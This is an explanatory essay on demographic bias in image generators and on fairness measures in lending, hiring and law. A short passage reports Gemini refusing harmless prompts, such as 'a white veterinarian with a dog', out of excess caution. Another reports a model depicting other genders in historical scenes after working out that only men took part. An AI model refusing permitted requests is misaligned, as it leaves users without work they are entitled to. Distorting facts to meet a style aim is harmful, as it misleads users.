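OpenAI first had to fix a gender bias that its own filtering had worsened in the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. The company had removed violent and sexual pictures, along with many harmless ones that its filters caught by mistake. To check the effect, it trained one test model on the original pictures and another on the filtered ones. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the first model drew more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", and the second drew almost only men.

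The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the filters might also be biased. Losses of that size would reduce the number of women in every 100 pictures from 20 to about 19, far too small a change to explain the result. The filters probably removed a much larger share of the pictures of female executives, or the model exaggerated the change.

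OpenAI then reweighted the remaining pictures using a classifier trained to predict whether a picture came from the original or the filtered collection. If the classifier assigned a picture an 80% probability of coming from the original, the picture's weight was 0.8/0.2, or 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values.

OpenAI's correction aimed to match the original data, in which men probably already dominated the pictures of chief executives. It therefore removed the bias the filters had added but left the historical bias in place. For the next version, the *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes replacing some of the broad filters with more specific ones, which kept more pictures of women in the training data.

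Other methods don't change the training data. Fair Diffusion, for example, steers the model as it generates a picture. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) grants that such methods can change how often different groups appear in the images, but criticizes them for not examining what the model treats as a generic human.

Adding words to prompts is the easiest method because it requires no retraining. Suppose a model shows women in 5% of its pictures for "a CEO", and the system secretly adds "female" to half of those prompts. If the model always follows the added word, women will appear in all of the pictures from the altered prompts and 5% of the rest, or 52.5% overall. But the same rule will also add "female" to prompts for "a medieval pope", unless something in the system distinguishes the two cases.

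### Did the fix work in DALL·E 2?

In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a new technique for prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI said it aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. Most firefighters are men, though about half of the world's population is female, so for this prompt OpenAI had in effect chosen a target share of women and described it as a base rate.

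In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This is hard to interpret without the starting figure, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked, but many users concluded that it added words to their prompts. Some had asked for a person holding a sign and found "black" or "female" written on it. In a press report in the AI Incident Database, Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, said this was surprising because generated pictures rarely contained coherent words that the user hadn't supplied.

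In an outside study, Bianchi and colleagues found a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features in DALL·E's pictures of occupations, but other stereotypes remained. When they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, the picture showed her apparently listening to someone else. When they replaced "disabled" with "blonde", the problem disappeared.

In early 2023, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, in *Stable Bias*, compared DALL·E 2 with two versions of Stable Diffusion on 146 occupations. They didn't want to assign a gender to people who don't exist, so they first generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that varied the wording for gender and ethnicity. Software sorted these into 24 groups of similar pictures. The researchers then checked which group each picture of a worker most resembled, and counted those that fell into groups associated with the word "woman":

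| Occupations, by women's share | Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

These figures measure resemblance and aren't exact counts of women, but a second method gave a similar result. When software wrote captions for the pictures, women made up 20% of the gendered mentions for DALL·E 2, compared with an average of 47% of workers in the occupations. DALL·E 2 was the most skewed of the three systems, even though its maker had announced a diversity fix.

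The two teams may not have been testing the same thing. Luccioni and colleagues used DALL·E 2 through OpenAI's interface for programmers and couldn't tell whether the company was altering their prompts, or even whether they reached the same model each day. If OpenAI applied the technique only in its own app, both results could be right. Or Bianchi's team, who judged these pictures by eye, may have seen an unusually varied selection.

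### One aim for every prompt

Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people at the beginning of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were angry about images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about apparent refusals to show white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

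The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

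These are two separate faults. The Viking images came from applying a sensible aim too widely. Refusing to draw "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples of a prompt that should work, is unrelated to any target share because the user has already specified the person.

Raghavan's distinction between generic and specific prompts explains the obvious mistakes, but many prompts fall between the two. "Someone walking a dog" leaves almost everything open. "A German soldier in 1943" describes a group whose makeup historians can estimate, even if the user doesn't mention race. "A CEO" names a job with a known workforce but gives no time or place. Google's aim of showing a range of people works for the dog walker but not for the soldier, and Raghavan doesn't discuss what it requires for the CEO.

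In August 2024, Google began letting users generate pictures of people again, with a newer model, Imagen 3. Paying customers who wrote in English got access first. Google continued to block photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

### What diversity prompts cost in accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the problem for historical scenes. They had GPT-4o list historical events and groups of participants, then used Wikipedia passages to record which races or genders took part. The final set had 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked a sample of 130 and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

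The team asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures of each group, with and without a request for diversity. A program called FairFace then sorted each face into one of seven racial categories. Accuracy was the share of categories that a picture correctly included or left out. For example, if everyone at an event was white but the picture showed white, Black and East Asian people, five of the seven categories would be correct, and its accuracy would be 71%.

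DALL·E 3's results for race were as follows. The last column converts the researchers' measure of excess diversity into a number of racial groups.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Extra racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No request for diversity | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with historical facts added | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| A reminder that people of any race can have the role | 56.4% | 2.2 |
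| The same, with historical facts added | 69.5% | 1.0 |

The diversity requests reduced accuracy by about eight percentage points. The paper's headline figure, a 182% increase in the gap between real and depicted diversity, is the average of four increases for DALL·E 3, roughly 50% and 63% for race and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender increases look so large mainly because the gap started small, growing from 5 points to 21. One of the two gender results also matches a Stable Diffusion result on all four measures, which looks like a copying error, so the race results are safer to rely on.

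DALL·E 3 made many apparent mistakes even without a request for diversity, so switching off the steering wouldn't have made its pictures accurate. Some of those mistakes may have come from FairFace, the program used to label race in the pictures. When another team checked FairFace on 100 generated pictures, it got race wrong about 20% of the time, so a picture of twenty white people could appear to include several races. These errors affect the comparison between prompts less, because FairFace labelled all of the pictures.

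Wan and colleagues added the historical facts by having a language model read Wikipedia passages about the event and write instructions about who took part. This more than made up for the loss of accuracy. The method had an advantage in the test, though, because the researchers had used the same kind of Wikipedia search to create the answer key. It would probably do worse on events that Wikipedia covers poorly.

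Merely telling the language model to think step by step was less reliable, especially for gender. The model sometimes worked out that only men had taken part in an event, but still planned to depict other genders to follow the request for diversity.

### Accurate about groups, fair to individuals

It can seem from these results that developers have to choose between accuracy and diversity. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, prove that such a trade-off exists, but only for answers to the same question. They score evenness from 0, when a model always gives the same answer, to 1, when it gives every answer equally often. For a question with two possible answers, a model that is right with probability a can have an evenness of at most:

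−a log₂(a) − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

The limit is 1 at 50% accuracy, 0.47 at 90%, and 0 for a model that is always right. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a model that always answers a factual question correctly cannot also vary its answer.

A model can still be accurate about groups and even-handed about individuals. Huang's team asked language models which group had the highest or lowest value on 19 American statistics, such as employment and crime rates. They also described scenes in which the model had to choose between individuals, such as a guard guessing which of four shoppers had stolen something. GPT-4o answered 96% of the factual questions about gender correctly and scored 98 out of 100 for gender fairness in the scenes.

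The separation wasn't perfect. When the researchers put the relevant statistic in the prompt and asked about the group with the highest rate, the six language models chose someone of that gender 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The image models did much worse on facts. DALL·E 3 did best, but drew the correct gender only 58% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the prompts asked for a portrait of a person "representing" the highest or lowest rate of something, and a portrait is a poor way to report a statistic. A high fairness score also doesn't mean that the pictures are diverse, because a model that draws a man every time treats the "highest" and "lowest" prompts alike and so gets a perfect score.

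Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, studied the opposite failure, in which a model ignores differences that matter. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by treating all groups the same. They then wrote 16,000 questions, half of which required the model to recognize a difference. One asks which headwear a shop that bans all headwear might refuse at a job interview. The answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion.

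GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B had nearly perfect scores on two popular older tests but rarely got above 75% on the new ones. Instructions to avoid bias made results worse in nearly every case. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither gender was. But prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to find some where there were none.

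A general instruction therefore fails in text for much the same reason it failed in Gemini's pictures. Wang and colleagues separate descriptive tasks, which concern how the world is, from normative ones, which depend on values. In a third kind, such as a prompt for "a CEO", it is unclear which the user wants. For these prompts they recommend giving the user a choice. Google Translate, for example, offers both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which doesn't specify gender.

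### Image generators in 2025 and 2026

Recent audits disagree about how skewed image generators still are, partly because they use different standards. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) compares every occupation with an even split between men and women. The researchers generated 50 pictures for each of 30 professions with each of four models, and found a statistically significant imbalance in more than 110 of the 120 cases. With 50 pictures, a split of about 33 to 17 counts as significant, so a model that showed women as 28% of chief executives, their actual share in the United States, would usually be counted as imbalanced.

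Other audits compare the pictures with the workforce. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* reports that, in stereotypically male jobs, men's share of the pictures was about 12 percentage points above their share in American labour data. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports larger gaps for Stable Diffusion. In version 1.5, women's share of the pictures was on average 27 points below their share of workers in the job. The gap grew to 31 points in the later SDXL, then fell to 20 in version 3 Medium, the newest of the three.

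*BAFIS* (2026) reports better results. DALL·E 3 and FLUX.1-dev, an open model, showed nearly equal numbers of men and women overall, and the models tested were no more skewed than German employment statistics. All but one showed a smaller share of men in technical and engineering jobs than the German figures. The comparison is approximate because the official categories don't match the 151 occupations in the test. As in the audit of people's own image searches, an even total can also hide skews in opposite directions.

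*BiasIG* (2026) covers eight models and finds that all but the oldest were fairly balanced by sex but much less so by race. One of the models balanced by sex was SDXL, which had the largest gender gap in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. The two audits used different prompts and measures, so both could be right. A developer and a critic could therefore cite real results to support opposite claims about SDXL.

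### The American government's response

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, which closely resembles the Gemini episode.

The order sets out two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating answers in favour of dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers may build in an ideological judgment if the user asks for it or can readily find out about it.

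In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put both principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. The rules apply only to government purchases, so a company may sell the public a different system. They cover models that answer in natural language, which includes chatbots but may not include programs that only make pictures.

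Supporters see the order as a reasonable condition for a customer to set. They argue that an agency asking for a picture of the Constitutional Convention needs it to show the people who attended, and that a vendor that secretly changes the request has supplied a faulty product. Critics object that the order is not neutral because it names one side's ideas as dogma. They also worry that companies will drop legitimate bias corrections for all customers rather than pay to maintain a separate government version or risk losing federal contracts.

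The first principle is easier to defend than the second, and it can support steering as well as count against it. A developer who raised Stable Diffusion's share of female judges to match the real share would make the pictures more accurate, even if the method was the same one that produced the Vikings. The order treats diversity as a threat to accuracy, which fits Gemini's historical pictures much better than it fits that correction.

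### What would an accurate picture of "a CEO" be?

One picture can't be accurate or inaccurate about a percentage. A portrait of a female chief executive shows someone who could exist, whatever share of chief executives are women. A single picture is inaccurate only if it shows something impossible or extremely unlikely, such as a Black founding father at the signing of the Declaration of Independence.

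Even a small set of pictures reveals little about the share of women a developer was aiming for. If a generator produces four independent pictures of one person each, the chance that none shows a woman is 63% with a target of 11% women, 27% with a target of 28% and 6% with an even split. A user who sees four men can't tell whether the developer aimed to match the Fortune 500, aimed to match all American chief executives or had no target.

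Over millions of pictures, the share of each demographic group becomes a property of the generator that can be compared with a population, but someone has to choose which population. OpenAI chose the world's population, most audits choose the American workforce, and the user who types a generic prompt hasn't chosen one.

The translation example suggests a practical approach: when a prompt doesn't specify gender and the system already produces four pictures, it could deliberately include both men and women and tell users it has done so. Disclosing the rule would also make the order's second principle easier to meet, since users could see the judgment behind the pictures. This approach wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the default should match the workforce, and better image models can't resolve that disagreement.

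## What changes when a model decides about people instead of depicting them?

When a model helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a prison sentence, even an accurate prediction can seriously harm someone. A person who searches for "CEO" and sees mostly men loses nothing immediately, but an applicant whom a bank turns down goes without the money, even if the bank was right about the risk. Correcting the disparity is also more expensive. A search engine can show ten women instead of three at almost no cost, but a loan that isn't repaid costs the bank money and can leave the borrower worse off.

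### A lender that makes no mistakes

Suppose 100 people from Group A and 100 from Group B apply for the same loan. In Group A, 80 would repay it, and in Group B, 60 would. The difference is entirely due to banks and employers having shut out Group B's parents and grandparents, which left its members with less family money to fall back on when they lose a job. The bank has a perfect model and lends to exactly the people who would repay, so it approves 80% of Group A and 60% of Group B.

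Two of the best-known tests of fairness disagree about this bank:

- *Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in each group. The bank fails, with 80% against 60%.
- *Equalised odds* requires the same error rates in each group. Among people who would repay, the same share of each group must get a loan, and the same goes for people who would default. The bank passes, because in both groups it approves everyone who would repay and no one who would default.

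A weaker version of equalised odds, called equal opportunity, looks only at the people who would repay. The bank passes that too.

Equalised odds misses the inherited gap because it compares people who have the same outcome, while the gap is a difference between groups in how common each outcome is. Demographic parity detects the gap but, as with the approval rates for laboratory technicians, does not show what caused it.

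### When the lender has to guess

No real bank predicts perfectly, so suppose this one knows only whether each applicant has savings. In both groups, 90% of savers and 40% of non-savers would repay. Group A has 80 savers and Group B has 40, so 80 people in Group A and 60 in Group B would repay, as before. The bank lends only to savers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a loan | 80 | 40 |
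| Refused, but would have repaid | 8 | 24 |
| Share of repayers who get a loan | 90% | 60% |
| Share of defaulters who get a loan | 40% | 10% |

The bank treats all savers alike, and 90% of its loans in each group succeed. But it now fails equalised odds, because it turns away three times as many reliable people from Group B. Eidelson (2021) argues in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that any algorithm designed to maximise accuracy will produce such disparities. Members of a disadvantaged group, including those who would have done well, more often have the traits that go with a bad outcome.

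Equalised odds can therefore detect part of an inherited inequality, as long as the predictions are imperfect. Better predictions would shrink the part it detects to nothing, but the gap between 80% and 60% would remain.

The same problem arises in court, where a mistake may deny someone their freedom rather than a loan. Edenberg and Wood discuss COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its scores were only slightly less predictive for Black men than for white men, but it wrongly marked many more Black defendants as likely to reoffend.

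### Measures that preserve inequality

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces its target labels exactly would always satisfy it, and "bias transforming" if such a model might not. Equalised odds and equal opportunity are bias preserving, while demographic parity is bias transforming. The paper classifies 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review as bias preserving, though two of those qualify only if a model can predict perfectly without using race or sex directly.

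Wachter and colleagues' main complaint is that people who choose a bias-preserving measure accept the historical labels as the right basis for decisions, often without realizing it. They begin with England's school-leaving exams, which the pandemic prevented in 2020. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that matched grades to each school's past results. It raised grades at small private schools and lowered them at large state schools, which had historically taught more students from ethnic minorities. After a public outcry, students' marks went up in line with their teachers' predictions. Wachter and colleagues say this fixed a technical fault, the capping of strong students' marks based on earlier students' results, but did nothing about the unequal schooling behind those results.

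"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" recommends bias-transforming measures for decisions about people. It interprets European non-discrimination law as aiming at "substantive equality", which means changing the conditions that keep groups unequal as well as applying the same rules to everyone. Under that interpretation, a company that uses a bias-preserving measure where inequality is already well established may give claimants initial evidence of discrimination, and would then have to justify the disparity between groups.

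Demographic parity is also easier to check than equalised odds. A bank can check parity from its own decisions, but to check equalised odds it needs to know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. Its records don't show that, just as a court's records don't show what detained defendants would have done if released.

The two names are stronger than the test justifies, though, because a bias-preserving measure can still change decisions when predictions are imperfect. In the savings example, the bank would have to lend to more people in Group B or fewer in Group A to satisfy equal opportunity.

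A bias-transforming measure can also leave the whole gap in approval rates in place. Conditional demographic parity, which Wachter and colleagues favour, compares approval rates only among people who are alike in some other respect, such as salary. If that respect is saving, the perfect lender passes, because it approves 90% of savers and 40% of everyone else in both groups. Its overall approval rates are still 80% and 60%. If Group B has fewer savers because of past exclusion, comparing people with equal savings hides the inequality that the measure was supposed to reveal.

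Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers could pick a convenient variable to hold constant. They reply that regulators and the people affected can challenge the choice if developers publish it. That is reasonable, but the argument about historical bias then becomes one about which variables a bank may hold constant.

### Is it wrong to act on an accurate prediction?

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the legal scholar Mayson (2019) compares prediction to a mirror of the past. If one group had more arrests in the data, a good model will predict more arrests for that group. Mayson rejects the three remedies that critics of criminal risk scores usually propose. Removing race and everything that correlates with it makes the predictions worse, and so does forcing them to be equal across groups. Returning to judges' intuitions replaces a clear mirror with a cloudy one, since judges also predict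 from the past.

Mayson's alternative depends on the data. If arrests are a poor record of offending and nothing better exists, she thinks courts have no basis for predicting serious crime and shouldn't predict "any arrest" just because it is easier to count. If the data do fairly represent serious crime, courts should keep the accurate prediction and change how they respond to it.

Suppose a tool correctly marks 30% of one group and 20% of another as high risk. If a high score means jail, the tool deepens the inequality. If it means a place in a treatment programme or help finding work, the group with more risk gets more help from the same scores. Offering support seems right for many defendants, but when someone is likely to attack a particular person next week, a job placement may not protect the victim, and Mayson recommends support only where possible.

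In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) asks what an individual decision-maker owes to someone others have already wronged. The paper focuses on cases where accurate data reflect the effects of injustice, a problem close to historical bias. In the published version, Hellman (2023) notes that such cases have received less attention than those where injustice makes the data inaccurate.

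In one of Hellman's examples, a woman whose partner abuses her is more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices risk accurately will charge her more. Hellman says the insurer "compounds" the injustice because it takes the wrong or its immediate effects as a reason for acting and makes the victim worse off. An employer also compounds an injustice when it rejects an applicant for lacking skills that an unjustly underfunded school never taught her, though the employer is less to blame than the state.

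Hellman concludes only that compounding an injustice is a reason against a decision, which other reasons can outweigh. The principle therefore requires the bank to give some weight to why Group B applicants are risky, but not to approve 80% of them. An ordinary objective for training a model does not take those causes into account.

It would also be hard to apply, because nobody can say which 20 of the 40 likely defaulters in Group B would have been able to repay without the exclusion.

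Eidelson avoids this problem by objecting to the pattern of disadvantage instead of the wrong to each person. When disadvantage follows race or gender, it isolates people, encourages stereotypes and makes later disadvantages worse. Decisions that accurately reward merit can reproduce that pattern, even if an all-knowing employer picks the people who would do the job best. On this view, the moral problem with accurate algorithms lies mostly in how societies hand out opportunities.

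The two views lead to different conclusions in some cases. If a fraudster ruined an applicant from a well-off group, Hellman's principle gives the bank a reason to go easier on that applicant, but Eidelson's argument does not. If an earthquake made a group poor, Eidelson could still object to decisions that kept it poor, while Hellman would have no injustice to point to. Eidelson thinks the forward-looking objection is the stronger one. It is certainly easier to use when setting a lending policy, since a bank can measure a pattern without investigating every applicant's family history.

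### The case for accurate predictions

People who defend accurate predictions can agree that the gap between Group A and Group B is unjust and still argue that a bank's risk model is the wrong place to fix it. Lowering the predicted risk doesn't give anybody savings. The bank may not have caused the exclusion, and if it alone bears the losses, it has a reason to avoid Group B's neighbourhoods. A government can spread the cost over all taxpayers through grants or loan guarantees, and it needs accurate figures to know how large those should be.

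This argument is convincing about the prediction but less so about the decision. In a 2018 paper that Eidelson cites, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that someone who cares about the makeup of the selected group should leave the estimate alone and change how they use it, such as by setting a different cut-off for each group. A bank can know that an applicant has a 75% chance of repaying and still choose to lend.

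Another risk is that each institution leaves the remedy to another and none provides it. An employer can correctly blame the schools, and a bank can correctly blame employers.

The strongest argument for accuracy is that a failed loan also hurts the borrower. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of one round of lending to study this. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points on a credit score and one who defaults loses 150. People who don't get a loan keep the score they had. The average change for a group is:

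Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that someone with that score gets a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in that person's score if they do.

The following table applies these numbers to the two groups of 100, whose outcomes the bank can predict perfectly. It assumes that a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns.

| Policy | Loans to A and B | Defaults | Bank's profit | Average change in A's score | Average change in B's score |
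|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone who would repay | 80 and 60 | 0 | 140 | +60 | +45 |
| Equal rates at 60% | 60 and 60 | 0 | 120 | +45 | +45 |
| Equal rates at 70% | 70 and 70 | 10 | 90 | +52.5 | +30 |
| Equal rates at 80% | 80 and 80 | 20 | 60 | +60 | +15 |

Demographic parity at 80% cuts Group B's average gain from 45 points to 15, because every extra loan goes to someone who will default. But the accurate policy widens the gap between the groups by 15 points, since more people in Group A get the chance to build a credit record. Only the second policy keeps the gap from growing, and it does so by refusing loans to 20 reliable people in Group A without helping anyone in Group B.

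### When extra loans help

Demographic parity looks better when predictions are uncertain. If a borrower has a probability ρ of repaying, the expected change in their score is 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ), which is positive when ρ is above 67%. The bank's expected profit is ρ − 4(1 − ρ), which is positive only when ρ is above 80%. Between 67% and 80%, a loan would raise the borrower's score on average, but the bank won't make it. A fairness rule that adds loans in this range helps the group, but one that pushes lending well below 67% can lower the group's average score.

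Liu and colleagues tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a good loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, but equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither rule lowered it, because a bank that cautious lends less to everyone.

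A bank that has to equalize its rates can either lend more to the smaller group or give up good loans to the larger one. When the smaller group is very small, lending more to it is usually cheaper, so the rule is more likely to make the bank lend that group too much.

The simulation used real scores but assumed the gains and losses, and it did not follow anyone who received an extra loan. It also assumed that a refusal has no effect, although a refused applicant may lose a house or turn to a more expensive lender. Its main lesson, that a rule meant to protect a group can harm it, doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

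Liu and colleagues also found that if a bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, fairness rules harm that group in fewer situations. Such measurement bias therefore strengthens the case for demographic parity. The objection that borrowers will default is strongest when the data are accurate, as they are in historical bias.

They suggest that a bank could instead choose the loans that would raise the disadvantaged group's average score the most, within a limit on lost profit. This aims directly at the borrowers' welfare but requires a good forecast of each loan's effect. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, developed a training method that keeps the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a limit that the user sets. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods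 that learn from past records, then use later outcomes to estimate delayed effects and adjust decisions. All of these methods require someone to decide which effects matter.

### Predictions that help make themselves true

A bank's decisions also change the data used to train its next model. Under the first policy in the table, Group B falls 15 points further behind, and a model trained on the new data will accurately reflect the wider gap.

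Eidelson describes a similar loop in hiring, drawing on earlier work by legal scholars and economists. Employers find that fewer members of a group have some skill and start treating group membership as a sign of lacking it. Members of the group then have less reason to spend years acquiring the skill, since employers will probably turn them down anyway, and this helps keep the employers' belief accurate.

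This weakens the argument that remedies belong elsewhere, because the decision-maker is no longer just reporting an inequality that other people caused. How much weaker the argument becomes depends on the size of the effect. Liu and colleagues modelled a single round, and they think that over longer periods changes in the wider economy could matter more than a lender's choices.

### When a fairness rule makes a model more accurate

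A fairness rule usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that it can raise accuracy when the labels are wrong.

Suppose the groups really are equal, and 80 of the 100 people in each would repay. Group A's records are correct. In Group B, a prejudiced manager picked 50 of the 80 reliable borrowers at random and recorded them as defaulters. The bank's other data separate the 80 reliable people from the other 20 in each group, but don't show which 50 the manager picked.

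A model trained in the ordinary way now rejects everyone in Group B. Of the group's 80 reliable people, 30 are recorded as having repaid and 50 as having defaulted, so approving all 80 produces 50 apparent mistakes, compared with 30 for rejecting them all.

Equal opportunity prevents this by requiring the model to approve the same share of recorded repayers in both groups. If it rejects all of Group B, it must also reject all of Group A, which would produce 110 apparent mistakes, 80 in Group A and 30 in Group B. Approving the 80 reliable people in each group produces only 50, so the trained model does that instead. It makes more apparent mistakes on the corrupted records than a model without the constraint, but it classifies every borrower correctly.

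Equalised odds fails in this example because it rules out the correct model. That model seems to approve 50 of Group B's 70 defaulters and none of Group A's 20 when it is checked against the false records.

Blum and Stangl show that, given unlimited data, equal opportunity works under quite broad conditions. For example, it recovers the best model if Group B is at most a quarter of the population and that model is wrong less than a third of the time. This holds even if the records mislabel or leave out almost all of Group B's good outcomes.

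But the proof assumes that the same share of each group would really succeed. In the original lending example, 60 people in Group B would repay and the records are correct, so there are no truer labels to recover. The perfect model already satisfies equal opportunity, so adding the rule changes nothing.

Using the rule on a wrong assumption can also do harm. Suppose the manager had been honest and only 30 people in Group B would repay. The bank's data would be the same, so training with equal opportunity would produce the same model, and 50 of its 80 loans to Group B would fail. The rule could correct an injustice or lead to bad loans, depending on how the records came about, and the bank can't tell which from the training data.

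*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and other fairness rules. The aim is still to recover the model that is most accurate on the uncorrupted data. If those data describe an unjust world, the recovered model will reflect that injustice.

### How American law treats the difference

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately affects a protected group without a business justification. An accurate model that never uses race may involve no disparate treatment, so disparate impact is the doctrine that comes closest to covering historical bias.

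The doctrine begins with selection rates, as demographic parity does. Under a rule of thumb federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer's selection rate for one group is evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If the 80% and 60% in the lending example were hiring rates, the ratio would be 75%, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. A model that accurately predicts performance has a good chance of passing this test, unless the applicants can identify an equally effective alternative with less effect on the group. Applicants can therefore challenge an inherited gap under American law, but accuracy is often an adequate defence. The law also limits the most direct remedy, since separate cut-offs for each race could count as disparate treatment.

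In April 2025, three months before the order on "woke AI", President Trump signed an order against the use of disparate-impact liability. It told federal agencies to make enforcing such rules a low priority. Supporters of the order argue that the doctrine treats unequal results as proof of wrongdoing and pressures employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. Its critics reply that hardly anyone can prove that an algorithm's owner intended to discriminate, so many harmful systems would go unchallenged without the doctrine.

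An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Applicants can still sue, but with less help from the government.

A current lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, shows the scale involved. Derek Mobley sued the company after more than 100 unsuccessful job applications. In May 2025, a federal judge in California preliminarily allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period in question. The company denies that its tools discriminate.

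The judge did not decide whether they do, and the total is not evidence either way. The applicants would need to compare rejection rates for older and younger people who applied for similar jobs. Even a clear gap would not show whether the software misjudged older applicants or accurately reflected a real difference. Workday's defence would be easier if the difference were real.

In its 2022 guidance on bias in AI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, divides bias into systemic, human, and statistical or computational. Systemic bias, which NIST notes is also called historical bias, comes from institutions whose procedures favour some groups over others, even if nobody involved is prejudiced. NIST advises organizations to look beyond their datasets, but the guidance is voluntary and sets no limit on how unequal a model's decisions may be.

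### How European law treats it

European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, explains that it covers neutral-looking rules that put a protected group at a disadvantage, and that it can involve historical bias in ordinary norms and policies. One of its examples is a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers, which excludes fluent applicants from other countries. As in the United States, an organization can defend such a rule. Under EU law, the rule needs a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

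The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Article 10 covers the data behind high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as a lender's decisions do.

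The lender's records of Group A and Group B would meet the requirements for accuracy and completeness. The duty to look for bias could still apply, because an accurate record can lead to indirect discrimination. But Article 10 doesn't set a target approval rate, so a developer could find the gap of 20 percentage points, document it carefully and conclude that the lender can justify it.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a European applicant who objects to an accurate model with unequal results has to rely mainly on older discrimination laws, under which the company may be able to justify those results.
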